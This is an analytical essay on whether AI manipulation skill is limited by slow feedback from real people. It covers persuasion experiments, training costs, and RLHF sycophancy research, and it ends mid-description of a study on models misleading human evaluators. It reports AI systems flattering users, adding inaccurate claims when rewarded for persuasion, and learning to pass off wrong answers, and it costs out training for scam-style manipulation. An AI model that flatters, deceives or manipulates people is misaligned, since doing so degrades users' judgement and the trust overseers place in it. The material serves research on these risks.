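# Is AI manipulation skill bottlenecked by slow feedback from real people?

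## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, want or do through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a vulnerability. In most research on AI persuasion, volunteers talk with a language model (a program that produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT) and report their views before and after. Researchers worry that a very skilled system could help run frauds and propaganda campaigns, or talk people into acting on its behalf. How skilled such systems become depends partly on how they learn. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, but a program learning to manipulate people seems to need real people, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent in their reactions. Researchers and forum writers disagree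 about whether that need will limit the skill.

NicholasKees, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, argues that the difficulty of getting feedback from real people will limit AI manipulation skill. In this view, current models get almost no direct practice with humans. They read a great deal of text about people, and developers reward them according to models of human preferences. Both could teach a system to predict what someone will do or believe, but not how to intervene in a social situation to change the outcome. To train a good persuader, a developer would have to hire large numbers of humans for it to practise on, or find a proxy, meaning a cheaper signal used in place of the outcome one cares about, such as success at persuading other AIs. NicholasKees's self-described naive guess is that good data would be extremely expensive and the proxies not especially good, so even very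 advanced systems would still have fairly poor social skills. This could be wrong if general intelligence brings social skill without much practice, or if a system can out-persuade people without much social skill because it knows more than they do.

A commenter in another LessWrong thread goes further, arguing that developers cannot improve persuasion through post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior, because nobody has a scalable way to measure how persuasive a given response was. The commenter adds that the earlier stage doesn't produce the skill by itself. This is too strong as it stands. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 42,000 British participants in which post-training for persuasion mattered even more than model size. Developers can therefore improve at least one kind of persuasion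 and measure the improvement in real people's attitudes. But the commenter was talking about "superpersuasion", something like the hold of a cult leader, and an experiment that moves political attitudes by some points on a scale doesn't show whether developers can train for that.

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, had taken nearly the opposite view. Barnes wrote that persuasion suits machine learning because feedback is plentiful and soon shows whether an attempt worked. A developer can test two versions of an advertisement against each other, or pay people to chat with the system and then ask for their opinions. Barnes conceded that the opinions people give right after a chat are a flawed reward, because they are short-term and may differ from what people actually believe. Data on lasting changes that affect how people act are harder to get, though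 follow-up surveys could supply some.

This reflects a more general disagreement about how fast AI can improve at tasks that can only be tested in the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to encounter real failures before they can learn from them. Developers must wait for that data, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, separates checkable tasks from "fuzzy" ones and classes persuasion as fuzzy. A computer can check a formal proof on its own, but testing whether a message changes someone's mind requires a person.

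### How a language model learns

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in text. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive and deceptive models, puts the amount of training text at hundreds of billions of words or more. Some of that text is rhetoric, argument and emotional appeal, so the model learns what persuasion sounds like.

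A model mostly cannot learn cause and effect by predicting the written record. Suppose salespeople speak boldly to customers who already look ready to buy. The record will show bold talk followed by sales, so a model that fits it well will predict a sale after bold talk, even if the boldness caused none of the sales. To find out what boldness does, someone has to vary it on purpose and watch how customers respond. NicholasKees describes this gap between predicting people and intervening on them.

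The next stage is post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. The signals cover several things, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight of each shape the model's final behaviour.

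Much of this scoring relies on ratings that people gave earlier. Developers collect preference data (records of which of several answers people rated higher) and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without a person reading them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people, or a reward model in their place, score highly. Live human feedback is narrower and includes only signals from real people responding to the model being trained, so it excludes stored ratings and simulated replies.

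Even so, "almost no practice" needs some qualification, because real people's reactions do reach the training of large chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose rewards included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes. But these ratings record approval, and a user can change their mind without pressing anything, or press thumbs-up because the answer agreed with what they already thought. It remains an open question how much a model can learn about changing minds from users' approval.

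### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. In their example, a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is persuading a client rationally, while one who shames the client's body is manipulating them, even though the goal of getting them to the gym is the same and may be good.

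One coach may well do both in the same session, and El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. Jones and Bergen add a borderline case, the selective use of true facts. They also define manipulation as covert, which seems too narrow, because a client can notice the shaming and still find that it has overridden their judgement.

An experiment that records only how far attitudes moved cannot separate manipulation from other persuasion, and neither can a reward based on that record. A model trained on that reward will drift towards whatever moves people, whether accurate facts or invented ones. Practice at manipulation is also likely to be scarcer than practice at persuasion in general, because few volunteers would knowingly sign up for it and researchers have ethical limits. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that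 practitioners find it hard to elicit a model's full persuasive ability in experiments, for both practical and ethical reasons.

The bottleneck claim could therefore hold for manipulation and fail for persuasion as a whole. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and traced the advantage to the systems providing more information, faster. That fits NicholasKees's second exception, the persuader who simply knows more, and is little evidence of skill at exploiting weaknesses.

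### Five problems that go by the name of slow feedback

"Slow" feedback on persuasion can mean at least five problems, and fixing one often does not fix the others.

Latency is how long one piece of feedback takes to arrive. Someone can state an opinion a minute after a chat ends, but it takes two months to find out whether they still hold it two months later. Latency slows learning most when each round has to build on the results of the last. Six rounds with an eight-week wait in each take forty-eight weeks, and adding participants does not shorten that time.

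Throughput is how many pieces of feedback a developer can collect at once, and it is closely tied to cost. A long wait doesn't limit throughput by itself, because many people can wait at the same time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots in an eight-week field experiment. Some of the chatbots covertly argued against the user's prior view on an economic policy. Nobody could measure the eight-week effect until the eight weeks were over, but then thousands of people could provide feedback. A company with millions of users could in principle collect far more feedback in the same two months.

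Barnes estimated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute chats. The public research effort is much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run dozens of studies on human influence with over 80,000 participants in two years, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

Feedback from real people is also noisy. People differ from each other, and the same person varies from one evening to the next, so a single conversation is weak evidence of whether a tactic works. A developer has to average over many conversations and compare them with a group that heard no argument. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many conversations. Long conversations add to the problem because twenty messages may produce only one rating on an attitude scale, and the developer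 can't tell from it which message changed the person's attitude.

Validity is a separate problem that more data will not fix. A signal is valid if it measures the outcome one cares about. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the standard cautionary example. A huge number of users can give them within seconds of an answer, at almost no cost. After the April 2025 update, the model became noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company thought that several changes had together caused the problem and that the ratings had likely amplified it, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. A few days before giving that explanation, OpenAI had admitted in its first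 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

So this signal was fast but wrong for OpenAI's purposes. It would mostly have suited a developer who wanted users to feel flattered, which is a reason to ask exactly what any signal would train a model to do.

The remaining problem is exploration, because a model learns only from tactics it tries. If a tactic appears in one conversation out of a hundred thousand, a sample of ten thousand will most likely not include it, and even a prompt and accurate reward can't reinforce it. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that reinforcement learning could find arguments that persuade in ways their human operators cannot understand, much as it has produced programs that play Go better than the people who built them. But exploration is easier in Go, where a program can easily try an odd move and the rules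 determine who won. An odd move in a conversation may end it, and the developer then needs another person.

Sorting the arguments this way removes some of the apparent conflict, and the people making them could all be right. Barnes is optimistic, in the technical sense only, about the latency and throughput of feedback, but makes an admission about its validity. NicholasKees worries about cost and whether proxies are valid. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly super persuasion will do* thinks that reinforcement learning could improve persuasion but that the feedback loop is "pretty long", a point about latency.

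### What the claim has to say

An input is a bottleneck on a skill if more of it would raise the skill and nothing cheaper can replace it. If live human feedback is the bottleneck on manipulation skill, then giving a model much more of it on its own attempts at manipulation should make that model considerably more successful with real people, and no cheaper source of learning should produce the same improvement. The claim is false if the extra feedback adds little, however expensive it is, or if a cheaper substitute works equally well, even if practising on live people also works.

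The claim also needs to specify a level of skill, because "poor social skills" could mean worse than an average person or worse than the best politician alive. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, uses a rough scale from the median human through the median professional and the human peak to better than any human, and counts long relationships and movement-building as part of the skill. Barnes proposed a more concrete test for "highly competent" persuasion, in which a person is told that the AI may lie to them and can fake images and video, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is an even chance that, for the next few days, the person trusts it more than their other sources of information.

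In 2021 Barnes gave a 15% chance that such a system would be technically possible, with roughly $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. She called the figure very made-up. One of her reasons for doubt was that humans evolved among other manipulative humans, so one would not expect them to have many easy weaknesses left. If she is right, a system could hit a ceiling even with unlimited practice, and that ceiling would not be evidence of a feedback bottleneck.

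Influence in the world is another separate matter. Simon and Tadepalli both think that a shortage of attention limits AI persuasion. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom responded. Low response rates limit what persuasive AI achieves, but they do not show that it needs more practice on live people. They are relevant to the bottleneck claim only to the extent that getting someone to listen is a social skill. It probably is, at least in part, and laboratory studies give a model no practice at it because their volunteers have already agreed to listen.

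### The order of the tests

The first step is to estimate what it would cost to train on live conversations with real people. If a developer can afford enough of them, feedback is not a bottleneck and the claim fails, at least for outcomes that show up quickly. The estimate has to include noise as well as wages, because the less information each conversation carries, the more conversations the developer has to pay for.

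If live practice turns out to be expensive, its substitutes need to be examined separately, because they fail for different reasons. The most widely used is preference ratings. *What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion*, another LessWrong post, argues that ordinary ratings already select for persuasion, because raters who cannot judge whether an answer is right will choose the one that convinces them. Another substitute is logged data, the records of past conversations and how people reacted to them, which any company with a popular chatbot has in large amounts. A third is a user simulator, a model that plays a human user. A second commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* responds to the complaint about long feedback loops by suggesting that, with a faithful enough simulation of a person, one can test many arguments on it and keep those that work.

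That reply depends on the words "faithful enough", so we need a separate test of transfer, meaning whether a skill learned with a proxy or a simulator still works on real people. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, an account of an experiment on a prediction-market site, argues that training on a large population of real users, say to earn commission on sales, would produce a super-persuader. The commenter thinks simulated users would help only up to a point, because a model can exploit them in ways that do not generalise to humans. A rising score against simulated users is therefore weak evidence of skill with real people until the same model is tested on them.

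The next test is whether models that never practised persuasion can persuade well. If they can, and they keep improving as they become more capable in general, then practice of any kind matters less than NicholasKees supposes. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. The easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence, and a sufficiently intelligent system could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both sides. But this argument covers only rational persuasion, so the test has to be run again on manipulation, where a general-purpose model could do much better or much worse.

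Slow outcomes, such as trust that builds over months or a fraud that takes half a year to pay off, come last because the claim could hold for them even if it fails everywhere else. Barnes thought the difficulty was manageable because even a reward based on someone's opinions several days later poses a much easier learning problem than acting in the world over days to years. She also argued that the attitude a person expresses during the conversation offers a quick proxy. One can test whether that proxy is good enough by comparing how well tactics work a few minutes after a conversation and weeks later. If the same tactics do best at both times, quick feedback can stand in for slow feedback. Otherwise, a developer who wants lasting effects will have to wait for the slow feedback.

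## Working out how much live human practice would be needed

A developer who trains a persuasive system on real people must at least know whether the latest version persuades better than the last one. The amount of practice required therefore depends on how many conversations that comparison takes, most of which are needed to overcome noise in the results.

### Telling two persuaders apart

Suppose a developer assigns people at random to talk to version A or version B, and afterwards asks everyone how far they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100. A standard formula gives the number of people to put in each group:

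n = 2 × 7.84 × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of conversations per group, with one conversation per person. δ (delta) is the smallest difference between the two versions that the developer wants to detect, in points on the scale. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how widely they spread around their group's average. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

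The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and it depends on how sure the developer wants to be. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally persuasive (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power).

If σ is 25 points, the developer needs 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450 conversations per group to detect a 2-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 9,800 per group, or 19,600 in all.

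People arrive with different opinions and mostly keep them, so most of that spread is unrelated to the persuader. A developer who asks for each person's opinion before the chat as well as after can subtract the part of the final answer that the first answer predicts. If the two answers have a correlation of ρ, this multiplies σ² by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8 the multiplier is 0.36, so the effective σ drops from 25 to 15 and the number of conversations needed in each group falls from 9,800 to about 3,530.

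These inputs are assumptions, but we can check them against a very large experiment. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the British experiment that Simon described, called the Levers study below. Working backwards from its standard errors gives a spread of between 15 and 16 points after adjusting for prior attitudes, almost exactly what the assumed figures predict.

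| Difference to detect | Conversations per group, unadjusted | Conversations per group, adjusted for prior attitudes | Participants' time for both groups, adjusted, at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,450 | 882 | $5,300 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,528 | $21,200 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 14,112 | $84,700 |

### Wages and waiting

The costs in the table assume nine minutes per chat, the average in the Levers study. Without the adjustment, the 19,600 chats for a 1-point comparison take 2,940 hours and cost about $59,000 at $20 an hour.

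If the chats ran one after another, day and night, they would take four months. But a language model can talk to many people at once, and with 500 people online at a time, they would take about six hours. In practice, recruitment is slower. Hackenburg and colleagues needed just over three weeks, from 17 April to 9 May 2025, to put 19,812 people through their third round of experiments. That is still quick, and it was an academic project using one recruitment platform in one country.

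In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes estimates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats, assuming the same wage. That would be enough chats for more than 4,000 tests of whether one version beats another by a point, with adjustment for prior attitudes, or about 1,000 tests for a half-point difference.

Finding people for 30 million conversations might be harder than paying for them. The Levers study had 42,357 different participants (76,977 if people who returned for a later round are counted again). Each of them would have to hold about 700 chats to reach Barnes's total. By then they would be very experienced with AI persuasion, and what worked on them might not work on anyone else. A developer with this budget would have to recruit in many countries or among people who already use its products.

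The wage bill also leaves out the platform's fees, computing, and the time people spend on questionnaires. But one conversation can serve several comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the model, its instructions and its access to personal information at the same time, so each chat helped to estimate the effect of all three. Even if the true cost were several times the wage bill, a large AI company could afford it.

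This estimate covers testing, not training. A learning algorithm doesn't need statistical proof that each small change helped. It can make many uncertain adjustments, whose errors partly cancel out over thousands of conversations. No formula gives the number of conversations required, so it has to be found by experiment.

### What the Levers study did

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiment in three rounds between December 2024 and May 2025, with British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. In the treatment groups, the model had instructions to argue for the position using one of eight strategies. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as pets or phones. Participants could collect their fee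 after two turns, but they stayed for seven on average.

The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points relative to the control group. Conversation beat a 200-word written message by 3 to 4 points. The table shows what the researchers gained by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
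| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
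| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with its August 2024 version | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |

The open models, which the researchers could download and retrain, were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one small and one about fifty times larger. The commercial models came from OpenAI and xAI. All of these models are now old, so we can't infer much from the absolute numbers about what current systems can do, but the comparisons are still relevant to how such systems learn.

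The estimate for computation pools all the models. The gain was a little larger, at 1.83 points, among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. It was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods. In this second group, the March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

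The small benefit from personal information suggests that a developer could learn from feedback pooled across people. If different people needed very different arguments, the developer would have to collect enough conversations for every type of person. Hackenburg and colleagues read their result as support for theories in which people respond to messages in fairly similar ways. If they are right, what a model learns from one participant should mostly apply to the next, at least in a short chat about policy.

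The result for facts and evidence counts against the bottleneck claim. On the open models, changing the instruction produced as large a gain as the reward model did, without any training. Finding the best of the eight instructions required an experiment, but that takes far less data than teaching a model a new skill.

### What 56,283 conversations taught

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first round, using the attitudes that people had reported before and after. At nine minutes per conversation and $20 an hour, the participants' time would cost about $169,000. Barnes's budget would buy more than 500 times as many conversations.

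The reward model, a version of GPT-4o, read a conversation up to a given point and predicted how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the later rounds, the chat model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third round), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. RLHF would also have retrained the chat model to write higher-scoring replies, but here the chat model did not change.

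This raised the small Llama model from 5.9 points to 9.0, slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the large one from 7.6 to 9.8. In short political conversations, then, a reward model built with data that cost less than a house in many cities can estimate the persuasiveness of a single reply well enough to be useful.

However, this was only partly live practice. Real people supplied the feedback, but most of them had been talking to GPT-4o, and the reward model trained on their conversations was then used to steer Llama. There was also only one cycle, with nobody collecting reactions to the improved system and retraining the reward model on them. Programs that learn by practice usually get good by repeating that cycle.

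Imitation was much less effective. The researchers excluded conversations with the weakest models, then selected the quarter of the remainder in which people had moved furthest beyond what their background and prior views predicted. Training the Llama models on about 9,300 of these conversations produced a gain of 0.26 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Noise can explain this. Suppose the true quality of conversations has a standard deviation of about 2 points, while the measured shifts have a standard deviation of 15.5. The average conversation in the top quarter will then look about 20 points better than expected, but only a third of a point of that comes from quality. The rest is luck in who the other person was. A model that copied these conversations perfectly would therefore gain about a third of a point, close to the measured gain. The 2-point figure is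 a guess, but any figure of that order gives a small gain. A reward model works better because it also learns from the failures and picks up patterns that recur across tens of thousands of chats.

### Why the commercial models gained so little

On commercial models the same method added only 0.63 points. The second round showed no gain (−0.08), but it had too few participants on those models to reliably detect a gain smaller than about 1.4 points. The third round had more than four times as many and showed a gain of 0.80 points.

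This matters because commercial models are closer to the systems that people worry about. The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that these models still had room to improve. The researchers think that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training, and the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The earlier one therefore had at least 3.5 points still to gain, and the reward model added 0.3. If commercial models had little left to learn, that would weaken the bottleneck claim, because ordinary development would already have taught them whatever live practice could.

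The two models that were already the most persuasive, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o, also improved the most in the third round, by 1.3 and 1.0 points respectively. The estimates are too rough to rank the models with confidence, but if there were a ceiling, the most persuasive models should have improved the least.

A better explanation is that the method was weak, because it only selects among existing replies. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 1.87 above it. Those gains assume the best reply is always picked, and a reward model that is only loosely accurate gets a fraction of them. Each extra candidate also adds less than the last, so doubling the gain from 12 would take about a thousand candidates.

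So the gain depends mainly on how much the candidate replies differ. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose between. The reward model also chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so it could not switch from telling stories to citing evidence. For these reasons, they think their result is probably a lower bound. In the terms of the previous section, this is a problem of exploration, because better feedback on the same 20 replies would not have produced new ones.

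The reward model may also have had too little data to help a stronger model. It learned enough from 56,283 conversations to help Llama, but the lessons that would help a stronger model may be subtler and take more conversations to separate from the noise. The experiment used a training set of only one size, so it can't settle this. A developer could find out by training reward models on, for example, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 conversations and testing each on new people. At nine minutes each, 500,000 conversations would cost about $1.5 million in wages. If the gains kept growing, more human feedback would be raising the skill, which must happen if feedback is the bottleneck. If they levelled off early, that would be evidence against the bottleneck claim, at least for short political chats.

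The 3.5-point jump in GPT-4o doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI has not published enough about the post-training behind it for outsiders to tell how much of the jump came from users' reactions and how much from something unrelated to persuasion.

### What the models learned to do

None of this was designed as practice at manipulation. The models became more persuasive mostly by making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could verify, and across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

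The extra claims probably don't explain all of the reward model's effect, though. On the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point out of the 2.32. The 0.30 figure is an average over different strategies and may not apply here, but the remaining gap is large enough that the reward model could also have learned something else, such as which facts to use or how to phrase them. Whether any of that bypassed people's reasoning is unknown.

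The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were more right than wrong. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims on the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points, and the March 2025 GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. When that GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of settings that the researchers predicted would persuade best, people's views moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among those who had disagreed at the start, but about 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

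Rewarding a model for changing attitudes can therefore lead it to produce falsehoods that nobody asked for. It's less clear that the falsehoods helped persuade anyone. The researchers told one group's model to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive, and it did no better than a model with ordinary instructions to use facts (0.7 points worse, within the margin of error). This is the closest the study came to testing manipulation directly, but it was a weak test of whether lying works because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

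The effects also faded, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remaining a month later. The written message kept about half of its smaller effect, so the conversation's lead shrank from 2.9 points to about 0.1, although the follow-up was too imprecise to rule out a gap of a point or two. A developer who looked only at the immediate answers would have concluded that conversation was clearly better. Training on the later answers would also require more people, because if the difference between two persuaders shrinks to 40% of its original size, detecting it takes about six times as many.

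### How much professionals learn from experience

Human persuaders practice on real people, sometimes for decades, so their performance helps show what such practice teaches. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared how well political professionals and members of the public could predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals, who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, did no better than the laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

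The Levers reward model predicted persuasiveness well enough to improve Llama's replies, which is evidence that persuasion is at least partly predictable and that practice could help. The sample-size formula suggests that people get too little usable feedback to learn which approaches work slightly better. A canvasser who talks to 20 people a day, 200 days a year, would need almost two years of conversations to tell apart two approaches that differ by one point. They would also have to choose the approach at random each time and give a questionnaire before and after each conversation. Real canvassers work without these measures and see only a nod or a closed door, and eventually an election result with many other causes.

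Ordinary experience thus gives people very little usable feedback, despite a lot of human contact. This supports part of NicholasKees's argument, since it suggests that nobody becomes a good judge of persuasive messages just by being around people. But an AI developer has an advantage here, because a reward model can learn from 56,000 conversations, more than any canvasser could remember and compare. The comparison has limits, because predicting which written message will work is a different skill from persuading someone in person, and a canvasser may be good at the second without being able to say why.

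Campaigns have got around the problem by running experiments. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed one testing platform's complete archive for the 2018 and 2020 US elections. It holds 146 experiments in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers concluded that such tests make advertising spending more effective, and that the best-funded campaigns benefit most.

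Experiments in the archive averaged about 3,400 respondents and four advertisements each. By the formula, that is a small sample for each advertisement, enough to detect large differences but not small ones. Campaigns pay for the tests anyway, which suggests that even coarse feedback from real people is worth having when intuition is so poor. A campaign makes a few advertisements, tests them and runs the best. This is the same procedure as choosing among 20 candidate replies, and it too can only find a good option if one is already among the candidates.

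### The price of practising manipulation

All the prices so far are for persuading consenting adults about public policy. Participants in the Levers study read on a form that they might talk to an AI, and the researchers explained the experiment's purpose afterwards. Manipulation practice would have different inputs, and most look worse for the developer.

In a staged scam, the outcome is whether the person hands over money. The spread of a yes-or-no outcome depends on how often the answer is yes. If one version succeeds 1% of the time and another 1.5%, the developer needs about 7,700 people per group to tell them apart. At rates of 0.1% and 0.15%, that rises to about 78,000. Asking for people's views beforehand won't reduce these numbers much, because nobody has paid before the attempt. The developer could reward an earlier sign of success, such as whether the person keeps replying, but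 would then be training on a proxy.

If each conversation took nine minutes, the harder of those comparisons would cost nearly half a million dollars in wages, which a large company could afford. Consent would be a bigger problem. People who know they are in a study of scams will be on their guard, and an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers deceive 150,000 people who don't know. A criminal group doesn't need ethics approval or have to pay its targets, but it has to find them and risks exposure with every attempt.

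## Checking what preference ratings already teach

Few people volunteer to let AI models practise manipulating them, but AI companies already hold large numbers of ratings from real people, which they collected to make chatbots more useful. Training on these ratings rewards a model for winning approval. If winning approval is similar enough to manipulating someone, developers have been giving their models practice without meaning to, and the shortage of volunteers hardly matters.

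### From paired answers to a trained model

The reward model in RLHF usually learns from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The most common way to link its scores to those choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that half of raters will pick A. If A is one point ahead, it predicts 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

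The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this step:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

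Suppose a user states a false belief, the model can either agree or correct them, and raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time. To fit those ratings, the reward model has to score agreement higher than correction by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2β).

| Strength of training (β) | Agreement, if the model started at 50% | Agreement, if the model started at 5% |
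|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 5 | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 88% | 28% |
| 20 | 98% | 74% |

So a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. If 55% of raters had instead preferred the correction, training at a strength of 10 would have cut agreement from 50% to 12%. Training can't make a tactic more common if the model never uses it, however well it would have scored, which is the exploration problem again.

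Real reward models favor agreeing with a user's wrong answer on some questions and correcting it on others. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

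They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that confirm it. Paid raters judging a stranger's conversation have less reason to favor answers that confirm the stranger's mistake. ChatGPT users who pressed thumbs-up were rating replies to their own prompts, and their ratings went into the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

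### What the early studies found

Research on sycophancy began with tests of whether models echo a user's opinions. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with stated views, then asked which of two positions the model supported. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models already sided with the user before any post-training, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. It also reports that a writer called nostalgebraist reran one of the tests in 2023 on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

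*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem even when they could identify the right poet. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied that the answer didn't seem right.

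To find out whether ratings were responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used those features to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A change of that size would raise an even chance to about 56%, close to the 55% in the example above.

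They also tested the preference model (or reward model) behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a sycophantic answer to a plain correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the sycophantic answers, which were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the plain corrections came with no explanation. The sycophantic answer usually lost to corrections that explained why the user was wrong, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

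Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while picking the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced others. The ratings rewarded agreement but also other qualities, so the net effect on sycophancy varied.

### Convincing people that wrong answers are right

Agreeing with a user takes little skill. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied whether RLHF makes a model better at passing off wrong answers as right ones, which is closer to manipulation.

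They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

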